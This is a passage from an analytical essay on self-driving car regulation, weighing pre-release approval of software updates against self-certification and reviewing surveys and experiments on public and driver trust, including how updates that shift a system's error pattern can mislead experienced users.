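Both problems are smaller if inspectors concentrate on behaviour. An inspector would learn very little from a detector's weights, so a company can keep them secret with almost no loss of safety. The inspector does need to be able to run the release on scenarios that the company hasn't seen. The draft allows for confirmatory tests of this general kind. By the "three divided by the miles" rule, 50 track tests without a failure show only that the car fails in fewer than about 6% of such situations, while 3,000 simulated tests without a failure lower the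 limit to 0.1%, provided the simulator is accurate. Such tests can't replace the manufacturer's own, but they can show whether its results are believable, and an authority can repeat them for each release.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Another objection is that people can be hurt while an authority examines an update that contains a safety fix. The Alliance warns that long reviews would delay technology that improves safety, and that extensive paperwork would slow companies that update their systems continuously.

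Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how often it catches a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the plywood fault injures someone once every 20 million miles, or 0.2 people a week. Delaying the fix four weeks for review would then lead to 0.8 injuries. Suppose also that one update in ten contains a regression that injures someone every 2 million miles, or two people a week, and that it would stay on the road for nine weeks, about as long as Waymo's school-bus fault did. Each regression would then injure 18 people, so without a review the expected harm is 0.1 × 18, or 1.8 injuries per update.

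| Share of regressions that the review catches | Injuries prevented | Injuries caused by the delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.90 | 0.80 | Prevents 0.10 |
| One in ten | 0.18 | 0.80 | Causes 0.62 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the two objections are connected. A slow review by inspectors who rarely find anything does more harm than good. A four-week review by capable inspectors prevents about as many injuries as the delay causes, and a one-week review is clearly worthwhile because the delay causes only 0.2 injuries.

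A company can also reduce the harm while it waits. Waymo took its cars off freeways until it had a fix for construction zones. In the plywood example, the company could make its cars slow down near building sites, a simple rule change that an authority could check in a day. An authority could also let the company release an urgent fix to part of the fleet immediately, before finishing its review. It should allow this only for narrow fixes, or companies would soon describe every update as urgent.

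### Faults found after release

Self-certification avoids the delay, but the regulator usually learns about a fault from cars already on the road. Waymo's faulty release had been in service for weeks before NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, and Tesla's Autopilot recall followed an investigation that took more than two years. In both cases, the public faced a risk that no one outside the company had agreed to.

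Defenders of the American system can reply that an approval authority might not have found these faults either. To catch the school-bus regression, an inspector would have had to test a car waiting for a stopped school bus and watch long enough to see the car drive off. An authority that relied on Waymo's own tests would have approved the update, because Waymo's reviewers had approved it.

Companies that certify their own cars also have strong reasons to be careful. A serious failure can lead to recalls, lawsuits and, in California, the loss of a permit, which ended Cruise's driverless service. But these threats do more to prevent failures that a company expects people to notice than to prevent a small rise in injuries hidden in the statistics, or a fault in a city where buses have no cameras to record it.

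The Alliance proposes a middle course for the United States, in which NHTSA would audit companies' safety documents without having to approve each car before it goes into service. Companies would not have to wait for approval, and inspectors could examine the documents before a crash. For software that changes every few weeks, the audits would have to include recent releases, and NHTSA, not the company, would have to choose which ones.

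## Surveys and experiments on public and driver trust

Most people never read a safety case, crash study or recall report, but they still decide whether to ride in a self-driving car, whether to cross the road in front of one, and how closely to watch the road when their own car is steering. Surveys record what people believe about these cars. Experiments can also test whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on a system where it works and step in where it doesn't.

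### Fear in the United States since 2017

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These results come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025):

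| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which probably explains much of the rise that spring. The larger rise between 2022 and 2023 has no obvious cause, since it came before the Cruise crash. Over the period Waymo grew from a small trial into a service that drives millions of miles a week, yet fear in 2025 was almost the same as in 2017.

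Small yearly changes in AAA's survey results mean little. AAA surveyed 888 adults in 2025, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, according to the car-buying guide Kelley Blue Book. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, chance could account for the five-point fall in the share of people who fear self-driving cars. The share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13%, slightly more than chance would be likely to produce, but it had been 15% in 2022.

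*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, is a better source on trends. The Foundation asked about 2,000 people a year the same questions, after showing them a video that explained the levels of automation. Trust in Level 2, where the driver must supervise, rose significantly, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 and comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

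The crash evidence suggests nearly the opposite. Waymo's Level 4 cars have the strongest safety record, while Level 2 is only as safe as the person watching it. Many respondents, though, have used Level 2 in their own cars, and nobody has used Level 5 because it doesn't exist. The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis passing school buses may have raised doubts. But it runs its surveys around July and August, before most of the 2025 school-bus coverage, so those stories can't explain the decline.

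The foundation also found 316 drivers who had answered both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred Level 4, 57% later chose a lower level. Disillusionment could explain this, but so could random changes of mind, because there are four levels below Level 4 and only one above it.

### How the question changes the answer

Three national polls within eight months asked about driverless cars in different ways. They are Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), a Gallup poll reported by James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, and a Pew Research Center survey reported by Bishop (2026) in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*.

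| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marist, July 2025, 1,542 adults | How likely people were to try a self-driving taxi "such as Waymo", if available | 56% not very or not at all likely |
| Gallup, October 2025 | Which mix of human-driven and driverless cars would make roads safest | 58% all or mostly human-driven, 19% all or mostly driverless |
| Pew, February 2026, 5,119 adults | How comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |

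Gallup had asked the same question in 2018, when 47% favoured human drivers and 28% favoured driverless cars. Confidence in driverless cars therefore fell while Waymo built up its record. But Gallup asked about a whole country of driverless cars from every manufacturer, and Waymo's record is weak evidence about that.

In San Francisco, by contrast, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by GrowSF, an advocacy group that favours the technology, reports that support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, found that only 42% called self-driving cars a good thing. The lower figure doesn't mean support fell sharply in a year, because the Chronicle let people choose "mixed emotions", which 39% did, and only 18% were negative.

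Britain has no comparable trend data. In *Technology Tracker* (Copp, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a government survey of 4,058 people, 58% agreed that self-driving technology was still unproven and 20% picked a reduction in driver errors as a safety advantage. The next wave (Copp, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) covered electric cars, e-scooters and e-cycles instead.

Opposition to self-driving cars isn't always a judgement about safety. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that they fear job losses most. A lower crash rate gives someone worried about jobs no reason to change their mind, so it would be a mistake to call their opposition badly calibrated.

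### Riders, non-riders and actual use

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Riding may make people more comfortable, but enthusiasts are also the most likely to seek out a ride. Pew's percentages imply that about three in ten of the most comfortable people had taken one, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That pattern could arise simply because enthusiasts who live near a service choose to ride, even if no ride changed anyone's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a first ride, ideally with free rides assigned at random.

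In a survey of more than 3,000 Americans reported by InsideEVs, people in cities with Waymo were more accepting of self-driving cars. Familiarity may have caused this, but Waymo may also have started in places that were already receptive.

It isn't clear who counts as a rider. Pew found that 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car, while Gallup had found 10% four months earlier. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults and put the figure at about one in fourteen. Moran (2026) reports that 11.5% of 1,000 people in Britain said in March 2026 that they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, although robotaxi fleets there were still testing. Some respondents were probably thinking of a driverless train or a friend's Tesla.

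Widespread fear and record ridership can coexist because a small group can take many rides. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If each customer took eight rides, that would be about 190,000 people, or less than 1% of the state's adults. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride service in the previous year. LAist adds ordinary reasons for not riding: the service didn't cover most of the county or any major airport, and most people there drive themselves.

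People also compare driverless rides with the alternatives, which a question about fear doesn't measure. The USC Schaeffer Center found that 21% of women in the Los Angeles survey considered driverless rides safe or very safe, but only 13% said so about rides with a human driver. Men showed no such difference. A woman who distrusts the software may still prefer it to being alone in a car with a stranger. Her choice is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

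### How safe people want the car to be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. People demanded extremely high safety before they would switch to a self-driving car. The researchers attributed this partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than a person, and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, both of which proved hard to change.

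The second belief changes what people compare a self-driving car with. Someone who thinks they crash half as often as the average driver would see no benefit in a car that halves the average crash rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% below its human benchmark, or 0.18 of it, which is still 64% below this person's supposed rate of 0.5. Waymo's record could therefore satisfy many people who overrate themselves, if they believed the figures.

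People also misjudge how safe human drivers are. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey in which 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. A technology that halved the real number would seem to offer no improvement to someone who believed that guess.

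I wouldn't call every demand for a high level of safety a bias, though. British and UN rules also set a standard above average driving, and a passenger who can't intervene has reason to want a larger safety margin than a driver who can.

### Drivers who watched and did not act

Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, according to a TBD National Center survey of 8,567 adults. However, having the controls does not guarantee that people will use them in time.

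*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable driver assistance system. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not respond. Some drivers received reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility.

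The drivers saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let them hit anything dangerous, which would make the crash rate higher than on a real road. The result is still a serious problem for any fix that relies on attention warnings, such as Tesla's Autopilot recall, because a camera can check where a driver is looking but not whether the driver understands that the car won't brake.

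Drivers formed this expectation after only half an hour of faultless driving, and some owners have it before they first use the system. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision.

### Malfunctions and explanations

In *The More You Know* (2020), Kraus, Scholz and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose over the first interactions, dropped after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without errors. In their second experiment, trust did not drop among people who had learned about the system's limitations beforehand.

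Participants regained their trust much faster than the evidence justified, because a short stretch without errors is poor evidence that a fault has gone. A car that makes a certain mistake once every 1,000 km will almost certainly drive the next 10 km without making it, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. The effect of explanation is also ambiguous. People who know about a limitation shouldn't be shocked when they meet it, but a company could also use a list of warnings to keep customers calm about failures that ought to worry them.

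Beggiato and Krems followed 51 drivers through three simulator sessions over six weeks in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (2013). Some read an accurate description of the system, while others read one that left out its problems. When drivers ran into problems they had not read about, their trust declined steadily. Problems they had read about reduced trust much less. However, drivers tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never met. Those may be the most dangerous, because they are rare enough to forget and the driver has no practice in handling them.

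To find out whether information improves calibration, researchers have to measure what people do as well as how they feel. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive user interfaces* (2013), Helldin and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowstorm and showed one of two groups a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Those drivers trusted the car less than the other group, yet they took over faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because they could see from the display when they needed to watch it. Lower trust combined with faster takeovers is much better evidence of calibration than a rise in trust would be.

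The display is only as accurate as the car's estimate of its own ability. Retraining can change that estimate, and if a new release overestimated the car's ability in some situations, drivers would learn to look away when they should be watching the road. Engineers would therefore have to retest the display along with the driving.

### Updates that break what users have learned

A person who uses an imperfect system for long enough learns where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes an experiment that tested what happens to that knowledge after an update. Over 150 rounds, online workers made decisions with help from an AI classifier and had to work out when to rely on it. At round 75 the researchers replaced the classifier, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time.

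The teams did better when the new version of the classifier kept the old pattern of errors but made fewer of them. When it introduced errors in new places, they did worse than teams that had received no update, even though their classifier was more accurate. Performance fell after the update and then settled as the workers learned the new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves users' knowledge with a compatibility score:

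$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose a driver using driver assistance regularly meets 100 kinds of difficult situation. The old release handles 80 of them, and the driver has learned to take over in the other 20. One update fixes five of those 20 and breaks nothing, while another fixes 15 but breaks ten of the original 80.

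| Release | Handled correctly | Failures the driver expects | Failures that surprise the driver | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 0 | – |
| New, breaks nothing | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| New, breaks ten | 85 | 5 | 10 | 87.5% |

Both updates have the same accuracy. The driver caught every failure before the update, but after the second update, ten failures occur that the driver has good reason not to expect. At least for a while, the experienced driver is worse off than a beginner who never trusts the system.

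The experiment differs from driving in ways that could make it overstate or understate the effect of an update on drivers. The workers found it easier to learn errors that followed a simple, consistent rule. A self-driving system's errors are less regular, so drivers may never learn the old pattern well enough to lose much when it changes. But a worker who misjudges the classifier loses a little time or money, while a driver may discover a new error by nearly hitting someone. The workers also had 75 rounds to adjust. A driver whose car changes every few weeks may meet a particular situation only once or twice before the next update.

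*Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017) records the six months that Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, spent with a Tesla Model S. She reported confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected interactions between functions, and difficulty building an accurate picture of what the car could do. Updates that changed the functions added to this difficulty because she had to revise what she had already learned. Unlike most owners, she knew what to look for and took notes, but this is one person's experience with one car, so it can't show how common the problem is.

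Developers can reduce the problem by training the new model to avoid errors the old one didn't make, though this sacrifices some accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) found that tailoring this training to individual users improved the trade-off by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. I doubt the gain is worth it for cars, because every driver would get a slightly different model and the company would have to produce safety evidence for each one.

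An update notice is a simpler remedy, but few controlled tests of such notices have been done in cars. A notice can list the changes that developers intended, but a regression is a change they didn't intend and usually don't know about. Waymo's engineers couldn't have warned anyone in August 2025 that their cars would drive past more school buses. A notice could still tell drivers to supervise the new release as if it were a new car. They probably wouldn't keep that up, since the drivers Beggiato and Krems studied quickly forgot limitations they never encountered.

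A proper trial would randomly assign drivers to receive a detailed notice, a general warning or nothing, and then measure how soon they intervened where the new release behaved differently. It should also include situations in which the release had improved, because a notice could lead drivers to take over everywhere, making them more cautious but no better at judging when to trust the system.

Passengers in a robotaxi have no such task, but people outside it rely on what they have learned about how it behaves. In the TBD National Center's survey, about a fifth of Americans said they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than in front of one with a human driver. If a new software release makes a car yield half a second later than before, the car travels another 5 metres in that time at 36 km/h. A pedestrian who crosses the same street every day has good reason to expect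 the old behaviour, gets no notice of the change, and cannot tell which release an approaching car is running.

### Reasons for a lay person to trust

Polls in Texas and Great Britain suggest that people want oversight of self-driving cars. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. In a March 2026 survey of 1,540 people in Great Britain, a clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before robotaxi services grow, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*.

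The most detailed evidence comes from the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, half of them for people who don't drive. Afterwards they asked which kind of evidence participants would trust most:

| Evidence | Number who chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
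| Real-world collision, injury or death figures | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare scenarios | 8 |
| Explanation of how the system works | 6 |
| Personal or public experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Participants said they distrusted information from manufacturers. One worried that companies would offer excellent service at first but that "things start getting diluted over the years". Some rural non-drivers wanted continuing public monitoring after release, with a review of the whole system whenever a fault appeared. The sample was small and not representative, but monitoring and review are sensible demands for software that changes.

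The study measured what people say they would trust, not whether their trust matches how safe a car actually is. Support for the "careful and competent" standard grew once participants understood that it meant better than the average driver, although nobody had shown them a car that met it. The availability of published data also built trust, even though participants admitted they might not look at all of it. A company with a bad safety record could therefore gain the same trust by publishing a lot of data, even if nobody read it.

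To test a measure such as certification properly, researchers would need good and bad releases. Certification improves calibration only if it makes people trust the good ones more than the bad ones. That depends mostly on the certifier. Suppose one release in ten contains a harmful regression, and that a reviewer never rejects a good release:

| Share of harmful releases the reviewer catches | Chance that an approved release is harmful |
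|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One in ten | 9.1% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 1.1% |

The passenger sees the same certificate in every row. One workshop participant said they would simply trust the government's word, assuming that all the testing had been done. That trust would be justified in the last row but badly mistaken in the second, and it is hard to know which row applies because authorities have limited experience with AI.

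One advantage of independent data is that lay people don't need to read it, as long as somebody competent and willing to criticise it does. Outsiders have been able to check Waymo's crash rate but not its competitors', so passengers have better grounds for trusting Waymo's average record than theirs, though those grounds are weaker for a week-old software release.

Disclosing failures should lower trust in a company that has many of them, and studies that count only high trust as success are measuring the wrong thing. Cruise withheld from regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and for a time people trusted its cars on a false basis. The experiments on explanation suggest that being open about a system's limits need not reduce trust in a company much in the long run, but they tested driver-assistance and simulated systems, not a robotaxi operator that admits to an injury.

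San Francisco is the closest thing to a test of how a regulator's power to stop operation affects public trust. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that net support rose from −7 points in its first poll, in September 2023, to +38 by July 2025. California suspended Cruise a month after the first poll. Residents may have been reassured that the state would remove an operator that hid a failure. The operator that stayed had a good safety record, so trust moved in the right direction. GrowSF credits familiarity, among other things, and 30% of supporters said one reason was that the cars were safer than human drivers. The polls cover one city and have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the suspension contributed.
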